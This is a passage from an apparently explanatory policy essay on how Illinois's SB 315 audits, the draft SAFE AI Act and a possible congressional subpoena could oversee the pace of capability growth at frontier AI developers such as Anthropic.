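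Illinois's SB 315 could do more. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a company's framework has an acceleration threshold, an auditor would have good reason to ask how the company knows that it hasn't crossed it. But if the auditor only has to verify that the company followed its own procedure, a company whose procedure calls for a survey of 16 staff could pass by running the survey, even if the answers showed very little. Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks also give them a reason to leave out inconvenient thresholds.

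The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, comes closest to covering acceleration. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Enforcing such a limit would require measuring the pace, so the evaluators would need much the same data that METR had. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic kept improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, it would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in almost three years.

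Congress could act sooner by subpoenaing Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that members should want to see METR's full assessment and whatever else the company knows. A committee could read the redacted evidence in private, which would partly address Anthropic's concern about its rivals. The committee would need its own experts to interpret the material, and they should write down their estimate before talking to either METR or Anthropic.
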